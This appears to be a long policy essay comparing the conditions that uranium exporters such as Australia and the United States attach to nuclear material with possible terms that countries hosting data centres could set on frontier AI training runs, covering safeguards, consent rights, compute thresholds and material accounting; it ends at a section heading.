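# Uranium supply conditions as a model for host-country oversight of AI training runs

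## What uranium exporters and compute hosts supply

Uranium supply conditions are terms that a state attaches to the nuclear material it exports and that still bind the buyer after delivery. Australia, Canada and the United States have sold uranium on such terms since the 1970s. The buyer promises to use the material peacefully, accepts inspections and must ask the exporter's permission before taking certain sensitive steps. These terms let the exporter earn money from uranium with some assurance that it is not helping anyone build a bomb.

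Whether a country that hosts AI data centres could adopt a uranium exporter's terms depends first on what each supplies. Both supply something that their customers badly want and could use in dangerous ways, but the two supplies are less alike than they first appear.

### From the mine to the reprocessing plant

The nuclear fuel cycle is the series of industrial steps that turns uranium ore into electricity and then deals with what is left. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites around the world, and its short 2011 guide *The nuclear fuel cycle* lists Kazakhstan, Canada and Australia as the largest producers of ore. A mill near the mine crushes the ore and extracts the uranium chemically, producing a uranium oxide powder called yellowcake. Mines usually sell uranium in this form.

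Yellowcake needs much more processing before it could be used in a weapon. Natural uranium is 99.3% uranium-238 and only 0.7% uranium-235, the lighter isotope (variant of the element) that does most of the splitting in a reactor. Most power reactors need fuel with 3–5% uranium-235. To reach that level, a conversion plant turns the yellowcake into a gas, and an enrichment plant spins the gas in centrifuges. The spinning pushes the heavier uranium-238 toward the wall and leaves gas richer in uranium-235 near the centre. A fuel plant then turns the enriched gas into an oxide, bakes it into ceramic pellets about a centimetre across and packs them into metal rods.

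The fuel spends three to six years in the reactor. During that time, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and becomes plutonium. Spent fuel is roughly 96% uranium, 1% plutonium and 3% highly radioactive waste. Some countries store spent fuel and plan to bury it. Others reprocess it, which means chemically separating the uranium and plutonium from the waste so that both can go into new fuel.

The material comes close to weapon use at two points in this chain, one of which is high enrichment. The IAEA's safeguards glossary sets the threshold at 20% uranium-235. Uranium above it counts as "direct use" material, which could be used in a bomb without further enrichment. Weapons-grade uranium is typically 90% or more, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics*, but all high enriched uranium is potentially usable by someone with enough of it and enough skill.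 The same primer calls enrichment, which is difficult and expensive, the main barrier to a uranium bomb.

The other point is separated plutonium. The plutonium in spent fuel could already make a bomb in principle, but it sits inside intensely radioactive waste, and reprocessing removes that obstacle. The IAEA estimates that a state with every plant ready and tested would need roughly three to twelve months to turn uranium enriched below 20% into metal bomb components. It would need one to three months for plutonium still in spent fuel, one to three weeks for pure plutonium oxide, and seven to ten days for plutonium metal.

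The agency also uses a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material at which it can no longer rule out that a bomb could be made. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in high enriched uranium. About 800 kg of spent fuel containing 1% plutonium would hold one significant quantity. Inspectors use these figures for planning. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns against reading them as the minimum for a weapon and notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium.

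Hardly any country carries out the whole nuclear fuel cycle at home. *The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, from Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade (DFAT), gives the example of a Japanese utility that buys Australian uranium, has it converted in Canada and enriched in France, makes the fuel in Japan and sends the spent fuel to Britain for reprocessing. The two sensitive steps, enrichment and reprocessing, happen in plants that Australian law does not reach. An exporter that wants a say over those steps therefore needs a commitment from another party.

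### Safeguards and supplier conditions

IAEA safeguards, which consist of accounting and inspection, are separate from an exporter's own conditions. A state without nuclear weapons that joins the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The state declares its nuclear material and plants, and inspectors check the declarations. The agreement covers all the material in the state's peaceful nuclear activities, whoever sold it, and its only purpose is to verify that nobody diverts the material to weapons. It allows the state to carry out enrichment and reprocessing under inspection.

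Supplier conditions come from a separate treaty between seller and buyer, and they apply to the seller's material instead of the buyer's whole nuclear industry. The Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office (ASNO) administers 25 such agreements covering 43 countries and Taiwan. These agreements add requirements beyond the IAEA's for transferring the material to a third country, enriching it to high levels and reprocessing it.

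Australia sets the conditions for its uranium exports but relies on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for much of the inspection. It will sell to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if IAEA safeguards apply to all of that state's nuclear activities, present and future. India has nuclear weapons and never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so its arrangement is narrower. The IAEA applies safeguards to India's civil facilities, and only those facilities may use Australian uranium. A country that set similar conditions for hosting AI training runs would not have an equivalent inspectorate to rely on, because no international agency inspects data centres.

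### What a training run is

A current AI model consists of a fixed set of arithmetic operations and a very large set of numbers called weights. A training run is the computation that produces those weights or substantially changes them. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next fragment of a text, and the computer measures the error, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats the process an enormous number of times. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the next stage, reinforcement learning, teaches models to solve science problems, write code and be useful assistants, among other things.

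AI training needs chips built to do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. A few companies, chiefly Nvidia, design them. *What you need to know about AI chips*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, reports that one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, makes nearly all the leading ones. Engineers pack dozens of chips into a rack and wire many racks together into a cluster that works as one machine.

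The usual measure of a run's size is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as one addition or one multiplication. The total is roughly

number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds × share of full speed achieved.

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the cluster that trained OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips. Each chip can perform around 3 × 10^14 operations a second, which gives 7.5 × 10^18 for the whole cluster. Epoch AI estimates that the complete run used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. At full speed, that would take 2.8 million seconds, a little over a month, but real clusters run well below full speed, so the actual run must have taken longer. The largest run that Epoch AI knew of in September 2026, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, more than twenty times as much as GPT-4's.

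Running a finished model, called inference, leaves its weights unchanged and uses the chips only to compute answers to users' questions. Data centres use the same kinds of chip for training and inference. OpenAI split its computing in 2025 roughly evenly between inference and research and training combined, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and in 2024 most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs. A government that knows a large data centre is busy therefore does not yet know whether anyone is training a model there.

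A training run produces a file of model weights. Anyone who holds the file can copy it at almost no cost and send it abroad over a network, which nobody can do with plutonium.

### Who takes part in a run abroad

Suppose a company trains a model in a country that is not its own. Up to five parties have a hand in the run.

| Party | What it brings | Common example |
|---|---|---|
| Chip exporter | Permission for the chips to leave | United States |
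| Host country | Land, power, permits, legal protection | United Arab Emirates |
| Operator | The data centre and its chips | Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle |
| Developer | The model design, data and training code | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Developer's home state | Law over the company itself | United States |

The chip exporter is the state whose export controls govern the chips, wherever they were made. In practice that is mainly the United States, although TSMC makes most of its chips in Taiwan. One party can also have two roles, as Google does when it both runs data centres and develops models. The United States is very often both the chip exporter and the developer's home state, so an American company training a model in the Gulf deals with the US government in both roles.

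Operator and developer need separate rows because they are often different companies. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use from cloud providers. Rivals also rent to each other. Epoch AI's table of the largest data centres lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as the user. A host that signs an agreement with the owner of a building may therefore have no agreement with the company doing the training.

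*The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank Brookings, lists abundant energy, quick permits, rapid connection to power and government subsidies as what host countries offer. Power is the most important of these. A single AI chip draws around 1,000 watts, so a cluster of 100,000 needs about 100 megawatts before cooling. Epoch AI expects US AI data centres to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. The upper figure is about half of France's generating capacity and 90% of Britain's.

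The host also supplies law and order. Its courts enforce the contracts, and its police and armed forces guard the site, though they cannot always protect it. In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centre facilities in the Middle East.

The host usually supplies the site and the electricity, while others bring in the chips and the model. China is an exception, with its own chip designer in Huawei and its own developers. Brookings notes that investors from the Emirates and Saudi Arabia have also used sovereign wealth to buy into AI infrastructure.

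The closest counterpart to a uranium exporter is the chip exporter, not the compute host. Both exporters ship a scarce physical good across a border, lose control of it there, and use conditions to keep some influence over what happens to it. The match is still loose, because a reactor uses up its fuel while a chip can be used for one training run after another. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the last frontier model trained on it.

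The host is more like France in the case of the Japanese utility, because the sensitive step takes place on its soil. Its advantage over Australia is that the data centre is subject to its own law, so during the run it needs no treaty to send in an official or refuse a permit, though how much power this gives it in practice is a separate question. Once the developer has moved the weights abroad, however, the host holds nothing the developer needs to use them. Unless the host has obtained a promise beforehand, its authority ends with the run, whereas Australia's conditions continue to apply to its uranium through four countries.

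### Which runs count as dangerous

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a system in which developers would notify "their host government" or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company renting out the computers would check the notification before granting access. "Host government" could mean the government of the developer's home state or of the country where the data centre stands, and these differ when a developer trains a model abroad. The scheme would begin with large runs only, so somebody has to decide which runs matter, and the term "dangerous training run" is ambiguous.

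The runs subject to oversight can be defined by size. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI's list, which goes up to about mid-2025, has 33 publicly disclosed models at or above it. Size is attractive as a trigger because an outsider can estimate it from the number of chips and how long they ran, but estimates made without that information are poor. When developers did not disclose these details, Epoch AI inferred the size of some runs from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI could not confidently place another 22 models below the threshold.

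A bigger worry is that the size of a training run is only loosely related to how dangerous the model is. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less training compute than the older GPT-4.5, although OpenAI probably spent more on developing it once experiments are included. Training methods also improve, so the same number of FLOP produces a more capable model each year. A kilogram of uranium-235, by contrast, is no more explosive now than it was in 1980, when the IAEA set its 25 kg figure.

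The other meaning is a run that someone expects to produce a specified capability, such as the ability to improve AI systems without human oversight, which is the outcome Kaplan most wants to avoid. This definition is closer to what people fear, but applying it requires forecasting what a run will produce. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on "common limits" and stay below each one until they have better ways to understand and monitor their models. The limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Its logarithm, the loss, is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each fragment that came next. A lower loss means better prediction and has tended to go with greater ability.

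Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, quotes the proposal and raises a practical problem. Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token, so a naive comparison would put them closer to any fixed limit than they are. This looks fixable, for instance by measuring per character of text. Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning is harder to address. Pretraining loss does not depend on that stage, so two models with the same loss could have very different skills after it.

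A host could roughly estimate a run's size from the number of chips and the electricity bill, but it would depend almost entirely on what the developer was willing to disclose to judge the expected capability.

No published proposal seems to adapt the uranium exporters' terms for use by countries that host data centres. Could a state that supplies the site and the power, but not the chips or the model, use similar terms to check or restrict dangerous training runs on its territory? Where would the comparison with uranium fail?

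## The conditions in uranium supply agreements

DFAT's *Australia's Uranium Export Policies* lists eight main conditions that Australia attaches to the uranium it exports. They apply to "Australian obligated nuclear material", meaning uranium sold under one of Australia's agreements and any nuclear material that a buyer makes from it. The United States and Canada sell on similar terms, with some important differences.

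### Australia's conditions, clause by clause

The buyer promises to use the material only for peaceful purposes. The military purposes that Australia forbids are nuclear weapons, any other nuclear explosive device, military reactors, military propulsion, depleted uranium munitions and the production of tritium for weapons. The ban on military propulsion goes further than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which does not forbid nuclear submarines. The ban on any nuclear explosive device also rules out a "peaceful" nuclear explosion, which is what India called its 1974 test.

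A buyer without nuclear weapons must have IAEA safeguards on its whole nuclear programme and an Additional Protocol, which is a further agreement with the agency. The protocol dates from 1997, after Iraq and North Korea had hidden weapons work from ordinary inspections. It lets inspectors visit places with no nuclear material, such as centrifuge workshops, and follow up signs of undeclared work, according to the Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington advocacy group. Nuclear-weapon states such as France face a lighter rule. France must keep Australian material in civil use and under its own safeguards agreement, but it can run a weapons programme with uranium from elsewhere.

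The buyer needs Australia's prior consent to transfer the material to another country, to enrich it to 20% uranium-235 or more, or to reprocess it. A utility does not need consent to enrich uranium for ordinary reactor fuel, which is below that threshold. Transfers require consent because a buyer could otherwise resell the uranium to a country where the other conditions might not apply.

A buyer can end IAEA inspection by leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which any member may do on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The agreements therefore include fallback safeguards, which take effect if treaty or IAEA safeguards stop applying for any reason. The buyer would then have to accept inspection under its agreement with Australia, although Australia would still have to find the inspectors.

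Buyers must also meet international standards for the physical security of the material. This condition is aimed more at thieves and saboteurs than at the buyer's government, and Australia also applies it to countries whose ports the uranium passes through. An arrangement short of a treaty is enough if such a country has an Additional Protocol and has joined the convention on protecting nuclear material, but otherwise Australia may require a treaty.

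The remaining conditions cover how the agreement is run and what happens if the buyer breaches it. ASNO and its counterpart in the buyer's country agree on detailed accounting procedures, and the two governments consult regularly. After a breach, Australia can demand the removal of its material, but it has no means of enforcing that claim, and a government that had decided to build a bomb would be unlikely to hand the uranium back. Cutting off future supply is a more credible penalty, at least for a buyer that still needs uranium.

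### Derived material and who inspects it

Australia's supply conditions also cover the plutonium produced from its uranium. An agreement that covered only the original uranium would not control the material most useful for a bomb. When a Japanese utility uses Australian uranium, the consent requirement applies to the plutonium in the spent fuel. If the utility has that fuel reprocessed, the same conditions apply to the separated plutonium and to new fuel made from it. ASNO and its counterparts track the material in accounting records, using rules that do not depend on identifying individual atoms.

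American conditions cover more, because the United States also sells reactors. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (2026), a Congressional Research Service guide by Kerr and Nikitin, explains that the conditions apply to plutonium a buyer produces with American equipment, even if the uranium came from another country. Plutonium made from Australian uranium can therefore carry both Australian and American obligations. The conditions also apply to facilities that a buyer builds with sensitive American technology. A country hosting a training run would likewise have to write conditions for something that does not exist yet, because the weights are produced only after the host agrees to supply the site and the power.

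IAEA inspectors visit the plants, while ASNO checks the buyer's reports against shipping documents, the IAEA's conclusions about the country, and calculations of how much uranium a reactor should have consumed and how much plutonium it should have made. ASNO officials also visit their counterparts. Australia decides whether a buyer may reprocess, but it relies largely on the IAEA to detect secret reprocessing.

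### The American and Canadian versions

Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act requires a cooperation agreement with another country before any significant nuclear export to it. Section 123a lists nine criteria that each of these "123 agreements" must meet. Congress tightened the rules in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978.

Canada set its supply conditions in two stages. India had made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada supplied, and that December the Canadian government announced new conditions. Buyers had to give a binding assurance that they would not use Canadian material, equipment or technology in any nuclear explosive device. They also had to accept safeguards on the supplied items for their lifetime and on every later generation of material derived from them. A buyer could still run an uninspected plant with uranium from another supplier. In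 December 1976 the government closed that gap for new contracts with non-nuclear-weapon states by requiring them to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty or accept equivalent safeguards on their whole nuclear programme.

| Condition | Australia | United States (Section 123a) | Canada (1974 and 1976 policies and the agreements under them) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden use | Any military or explosive purpose | Any explosive device or other military purpose | Any nuclear explosive device |
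| Safeguards in a non-nuclear-weapon state | Whole nuclear programme, plus an Additional Protocol | Whole programme, and permanently on what the United States supplied | Canadian items and derived material from 1974; whole programme from 1976 |
| Consent to retransfer or reprocess | Required | Required | Required |
| Consent to enrich | At 20% or more | At any level | At 20% or more |
| Consent to store separated plutonium and high enriched uranium | Not among the main conditions | Required | Required |

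The difference over enrichment probably reflects what each country sells. Most reactors cannot use Australian yellowcake until someone enriches it, so a rule requiring consent for enrichment at every level would mean a separate approval for nearly every sale. The United States exports fuel that is already enriched, so it has less reason to expect further enrichment.

The American right of return is narrower than the Australian one. The United States can demand its material and equipment back if the buyer tests a nuclear device, or terminates or abrogates its IAEA safeguards agreement. Australia's supply agreements provide for removal after any breach.

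### A Swiss request for plutonium

In August 1985 the United States approved a Swiss request to ship separated plutonium from France to Germany, where a plant would make it into new fuel, and then to Switzerland for experimental use in a power reactor. The plutonium came from American fuel that the Swiss had used in their reactors and, with US permission, sent to France for reprocessing.

Such an approval is a "subsequent arrangement" under Section 131 of the US Atomic Energy Act, which sets the procedure. The Secretary of Energy decides after consulting other departments and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the agency that licenses nuclear exports. If one of them believes the arrangement might significantly contribute to proliferation, the government must prepare a written assessment of the danger. The Secretary publishes a determination in the *Federal Register*, the government's official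 journal, that the arrangement "will not be inimical to the common defense and security". The arrangement cannot take effect until at least 15 days after publication.

Reprocessing and any transfer of more than 500 grams of separated plutonium, a sixteenth of the IAEA's significant quantity, must meet further requirements. The Secretary must send the foreign affairs committees of both houses of Congress a report explaining the reasons for approval, then wait for 15 days of continuous session. The wait gives Congress time to object, but approval does not require a vote. The Secretaries of Energy and State must also judge that the arrangement will not significantly increase the risk of proliferation. Their "foremost consideration" must be whether the United States would have timely warning of a diversion, well before the country could turn the material into a bomb.

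Leonard Weiss, an aide to Senator John Glenn, who was a principal sponsor of the 1978 act, turned this test into a comparison of times. Conversion time is how long the country needs to make a bomb from the diverted material. Detection time is how long the diversion goes unnoticed. Then

warning time = conversion time − detection time,

and the warning is timely if it exceeds reaction time, the time that the United States needs to organise an effective diplomatic response.

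Reprocessing uses up most of the available warning time before any diversion has taken place. The IAEA estimates that a state would need one to three months to turn plutonium in spent fuel into weapon components, but only one to three weeks if it started with pure plutonium oxide. If a diversion went unnoticed for two weeks, between two and eleven weeks would remain for diplomacy in the first case. In the second, at most one week would remain, and the state might have finished before anyone knew.

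This standard is also stricter than the IAEA's. Greenberg (2019), in *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the “Timely Warning” Standard*, points out that the agency aims at timely *detection*, which means discovering a diversion within the conversion time. An inspector could meet that goal with only a day left, which would give diplomats little time to act.

In its report on the Swiss request, the Energy Department barely attempted such a calculation. It cited the "non-proliferation credentials" of the countries involved and said it believed the IAEA was applying effective safeguards where the plutonium would go. A report on a Japanese request used almost identical language. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission agreed that neither transfer would significantly raise the risk of proliferation. But it objected that Congress had meant timely warning to be an essentially technical matter,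 so political factors belonged only in the overall judgement of risk.

Glenn asked Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), for a legal opinion. GAO's *B-219816, Jan 28, 1988* (1988) concluded that the law allowed officials to consider political factors, but that these could not override the need for a technical assessment. The two reports contained so little analysis that GAO could not tell whether the government had properly carried out that assessment.

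### From single requests to 30-year consents

Before 1978 the United States granted reprocessing requests "almost as a matter of course", according to a law review article that Greenberg quotes. The Carter administration then reviewed each request separately. The first approval under Section 131 was for a request Japan made in August 1978 to send spent fuel to Britain for reprocessing, and Japan continued to obtain such approvals for the next decade.

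The Reagan administration found this too restrictive for close allies. It announced in 1981 that it would not "inhibit or set back" civil reprocessing in countries with advanced nuclear programmes where it saw no proliferation risk. A year later it offered long-term approvals for the life of "specific, carefully defined programs". Under this arrangement, known as programmatic consent, the exporter approves a whole course of activity in advance instead of examining each shipment.

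In 1984, Sweden and Norway received approval for 30 years to have their spent fuel reprocessed at two plants, La Hague in France and Sellafield in Britain. Both plants are in countries that have nuclear weapons, and the approval did not cover sending the separated plutonium back to Sweden or Norway.

Japan's 1988 agreement went much further. It gave 30 years' advance consent to reprocessing in Europe and Japan, including at plants that did not yet exist. A separate 30-year approval covered shipping the plutonium from Europe to Japan by sea. The main text kept the American consent rights that Section 123 requires, while an implementing agreement used those rights to grant consent for the whole period. The United States could suspend its consent only in the "most extreme circumstances of exceptional concern", and then only as briefly and narrowly as possible. The 1996 agreement with Euratom,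 the European Atomic Energy Community, dropped even the formal consent clause and authorised reprocessing at any facility that Euratom chose to designate.

Australia has also given programmatic consent to reprocessing by Euratom and Japan. It intends the separated plutonium to go into mixed oxide fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium for power reactors.

India's agreement with the United States granted consent to reprocess on tighter terms, only after India had built a new national plant under IAEA safeguards. A later arrangement, signed on July 30, 2010, governs the operation of two such plants and lets American officials inspect their physical security. Congress could have blocked it within 30 days of continuous session but did not. India does not have to ask about each batch of fuel, but it would need a new arrangement with the United States to add a third plant for fuel from American-supplied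 reactors.

Greenberg argues that long advance consents depart from the 1978 law. Section 123a forbids reprocessing "without the prior approval of the United States", and this requirement has no effect if the agreement itself can give that approval. A *subsequent* arrangement should come after the agreement. Greenberg also cites Section 131, which requires officials to compare the risk with that existing "at the time that approval is requested". Officials might be able to do this for a shipment leaving this year, but not for reprocessing 30 years from now. Congress also loses its chance to review the approval again when a government falls or relations worsen.

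The executive branch answered that it was using its consent rights, not surrendering them. In 1982 Ambassador Richard Kennedy told Congress that the long-term arrangements were a way of "implementing" those rights. The administration based its finding of timely warning for Japan on evidence that included the country's industrial and scientific capabilities, the plutonium available there, and political and trade indicators.

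GAO accepted part of this answer. It found nothing in the law that explicitly barred advance approval, and it judged the agreements with Sweden, Norway and Finland permissible. But it warned that the timely warning standard might be impossible to meet when the reprocessing took place in a country without nuclear weapons, such as Japan, or the plutonium was returned to one. In a second opinion a month later, which Greenberg cites, GAO concluded that nobody could be confident of timely warning over 30 years. The Senate nevertheless rejected a resolution against the Japanese agreement by 53 votes to 30.

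Greenberg's point about forecasting is stronger than the argument from the word "subsequent", because GAO examined the statute closely and found no clear prohibition. Neither argument is likely to succeed in court. In 1985, a federal judge dismissed a challenge to the Swedish and Norwegian agreements as a political question. Greenberg concedes that judges would defer to the executive branch and would treat Congress's long acquiescence as ratification. The Supreme Court overruled the main precedent for such deference in 2024, but judges could still rely on Congress's acquiescence.

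### The Emirates and Saudi Arabia

A consent right covers only material or technology that carries the exporter's conditions, so a buyer can still build its own enrichment plant and feed it with uranium from elsewhere. In its 2009 agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates made a broader promise that it "shall not possess sensitive nuclear facilities within its territory" and shall not enrich or reprocess material there, whoever supplied it. If the Emirates breaks the promise, the United States may end cooperation and demand the return of what it supplied. The Emirates also had to bring an Additional Protocol into force before American exports could begin.

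American officials called this the "gold standard" and hoped other countries in the region would follow. But the Atomic Energy Act does not require it, and in 2013 the Obama administration decided not to demand it of every partner. Vietnam's agreement the following year contained only a political commitment, in the preamble, to rely on the international market for fuel.

By contrast, the agreement that the United States and Saudi Arabia signed in July 2026 could allow enrichment. The Arms Control Association, which opposes the agreement, quotes its central provision that uranium under the agreement "may be enriched if the parties agree in writing" after a two-year joint study. A Saudi plant using American technology could enrich uranium to 5%, and to as much as 20% after a further study. The United States has never before transferred enrichment technology to a country without nuclear weapons.

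In *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*, Davenport (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that if the study goes against enrichment, Saudi Arabia would be free after ten years to enrich uranium on its own or with another partner. Two side letters remain classified, so outsiders cannot check whether they contain this term.

Saudi Arabia does not have to adopt an Additional Protocol either. A separate safeguards agreement gives IAEA inspectors access at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site, and lets them take environmental samples. It applies only to "covered sites", where the Saudis do nuclear work under the agreement with the United States. If questions remain after a visit, the two governments must consult the IAEA about how to resolve them, but the Arms Control Association finds no duty to open an undeclared site. Ordinary safeguards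 would still apply to the rest of the Saudi programme, but they are weakest at detecting hidden plants, and centrifuges are easy to hide.

The Trump administration considers these inspections an adequate substitute for the protocol, and it described the nonproliferation terms as strong in its assessment for Congress. Supporters of the agreement also argue that without it, Russia or China would supply the Saudis and require fewer safeguards. The Arms Control Association replies that neither country has sold Saudi Arabia enrichment technology, and that both belong to a group of nuclear suppliers whose guidelines discourage such sales. Some outside specialists are less critical, including Nephew (2026) in *The Real U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is Better Than We Thought*.

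The agreement keeps the American veto over enriching American-supplied uranium. But it lacks the Emirati promise not to enrich any other uranium, a promise that would matter if the Saudis later built a plant without American help. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that if Iran developed a bomb, his country would follow "as soon as possible."

President Trump sent the agreement to Congress on August 24, 2026. It takes effect after 90 days of continuous session unless Congress enacts a resolution against it, which the president can veto. On December 1 the sponsors of a Senate resolution expected a vote within days, but Zengerle (2026), in *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*, thought the resolution unlikely to pass both houses. AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states, expected the agreement to enter into force later in December (*Congress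 and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026). If Congress adjourns for good before the 90 days are up, the count starts again in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both houses. Trump has insisted that Saudi Arabia join the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel, before cooperation goes ahead, but the agreement contains no such condition.

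## How exporters account for uranium after it leaves

Australia, Canada and the United States keep accounts of the uranium they have sold and make their buyers report on it, because a consent right is little use to an exporter that has lost track of the material. But according to *Australia's bilateral safeguards*, an Australian parliamentary committee's review of the country's system, some producers attach no conditions to their uranium, and some countries that handle it along the way require peaceful use but do not try to track it.

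### From the drum to the annual report

ASNO first records each consignment at the shipper's weight. It then notifies the nuclear authority in the receiving country, which confirms that the shipment has arrived, according to ASNO's *Output 1.3* for 2020. If the receiver measures a different weight, ASNO corrects its entry. *Output 1.3* for 2021 reports 40 shipments that year, which ASNO took an average of 2.1 days to approve.

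The IAEA applies its full safeguards only once a conversion plant starts processing the yellowcake. Before that, the exporting and importing countries each report the shipment to the agency so that it can match the two records. Problems during transport are usually minor. In March 2024, a driver abroad came back from a break to find a broken seal and an open container door. ASNO investigated with the local regulator, which accounted for all of the uranium.

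Once the uranium is in a plant, Australia relies on the operator's records. Operators already keep detailed records for the IAEA, down to individually numbered fuel elements. To meet Australia's requirement, they usually add a column to the IAEA form and enter "A" or "AUS" beside each Australian batch.

Every year each partner country tells ASNO how much Australian material it holds at each stage of the fuel cycle and how much has changed form. John Carlson, then the head of ASNO, told the parliamentary committee in October 2005 that because uranium crosses so many borders, ASNO could compare one country's report of what it sent with another's report of what it received. He said his staff also checked the reported plutonium against what each type of reactor should produce.

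ASNO and its counterparts settle discrepancies partly through reconciliation visits, where officials go through the two sets of accounts together. The pandemic stopped the visits until May 2022, and ASNO used calls and email instead. Reconciliation is laborious, and ASNO started developing a common format for partner reports only in 2023. It hopes the format will eventually let it automate the work.

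Australia has set no end date for tracking the uranium it exports. Its uranium producers pay a charge that covers the cost of tracking, which ASNO's *Cost Recovery Implementation Statement* (2024) calculates over 200 years. Most of the effort comes in the first 20 years, while the material is moving between plants. After that, it is more likely to be in storage as spent fuel or depleted uranium. ASNO says it does not intend to stop after 200 years and would have to continue even if Australia closed its mines.

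### Equivalence and proportionality

Processing plants mix uranium from many suppliers, so nobody can pick out the Australian atoms afterwards. Exporters therefore attach their conditions to quantities of uranium, using two accounting rules.

Under the equivalence principle, when Australian material loses its separate identity, for instance by mixing, an equal quantity of the mixed material counts as Australian. DFAT notes that the buyer may not substitute material of lower quality, so natural uranium cannot replace enriched uranium.

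Under the proportionality principle, when a plant processes the mixture or a reactor irradiates it, the same share of the resulting material counts as Australian as in the input. In evidence published by the Parliament of Australia, the safeguards office compared the system to a bank, where depositors expect to get their money back but not the same notes and coins.

Suppose an enrichment plant takes in 100 t of natural uranium, which is 0.711% uranium-235. It produces reactor-grade uranium at 4.5% and leaves behind depleted uranium, called tails, at 0.25%. The total weight and the weight of uranium-235 must both balance, so

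product = 100 × (0.711 − 0.25) / (4.5 − 0.25) ≈ 10.85 t,

and the other 89.15 t is tails. If 40 t of the feed was Australian, 40% of each output carries Australian obligations.

| | Total uranium | Uranium-235 in it | Australian share (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed | 100 t | 711 kg | 40 t |
| Product | 10.85 t | 488 kg | 4.34 t |
| Tails | 89.15 t | 223 kg | 35.66 t |

The buyer cannot assign all the Australian obligations to the nearly worthless tails and keep the product free of them. The same rule applies in the reactor. If the whole 10.85 t becomes spent fuel containing about 1% plutonium, that is roughly 108 kg of plutonium, of which 43 kg carries Australian obligations. The arithmetic works only because uranium, unlike a file of model weights, cannot be copied, and whatever enters a plant must leave it, stay there or split in a reactor.

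Some critics regard this as a retreat. Richard Broinowski, who wrote a book on Australia's nuclear policy, told the parliamentary committee that the government had adopted equivalence in 1986 to make its uranium easier to sell. He said it was impossible to track "every single gram". ASNO replied that the principle had applied since the first of the current agreements, with South Korea in 1979, and that no country tries to track atoms. ASNO's argument is stronger, because an exporter can't tell which atoms are its own once a plant has mixed the uranium.

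### What Australia has abroad

At the end of 2023, Australian obligations covered nearly 239,000 t of material.

| Category | Tonnes | Held in |
|---|---|---|
| Depleted uranium | 150,546 | Canada, China, EU, Japan, South Korea, Russia, UK, US |
| Natural uranium | 38,483 | Canada, China, EU, India, Japan, South Korea, UK, US |
| Uranium in enrichment plants | 27,932 | China, EU, Japan, UK, US |
| Low enriched uranium | 21,547 | Canada, China, EU, Japan, Mexico, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan, UK, US, Ukraine |
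| Plutonium in irradiated fuel | 232 | Canada, China, EU, Japan, Mexico, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan, UK, US |
| Separated plutonium | 11.1 | EU, Japan, UK |
| Total as printed | 238,741 | |

Reactors destroy very little of the uranium Australia sells. By the end of 2021, Australia had exported 231,226 t under its agreements and was still tracking 229,293 t. The other 1,933 t, less than 1%, is uranium and plutonium that reactors had split into lighter elements. Those elements are useless for a bomb, so neither ASNO nor the IAEA tracks them. Nearly two-thirds of the material still tracked is depleted uranium, the least useful type in the inventory.

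Separated plutonium is the smallest category in the accounts, but it deserves the most attention. The accounts showed 1.5 t at the end of 2021, all of it in the European Union and Japan, and 11 t a year later. ASNO explained in a footnote that Britain had agreed to report irradiated and separated plutonium as distinct categories, and that some plutonium at Sellafield, the British reprocessing site, had been listed as irradiated when it was in fact separated.

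Nobody had lost any plutonium, and Britain already has nuclear weapons, so the practical danger was slight. But the distinction between irradiated and separated plutonium is the most important one for making a bomb, and for years the accounts had several tonnes in the wrong category. ASNO's cross-checks did not keep that error out of its published tables. The printed totals for 2022 and 2023 are also each 10 t lower than the sum of their rows. This looks like an addition error, perhaps made when the plutonium figure changed.

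### How much is enough for a bomb, and how soon inspectors should notice

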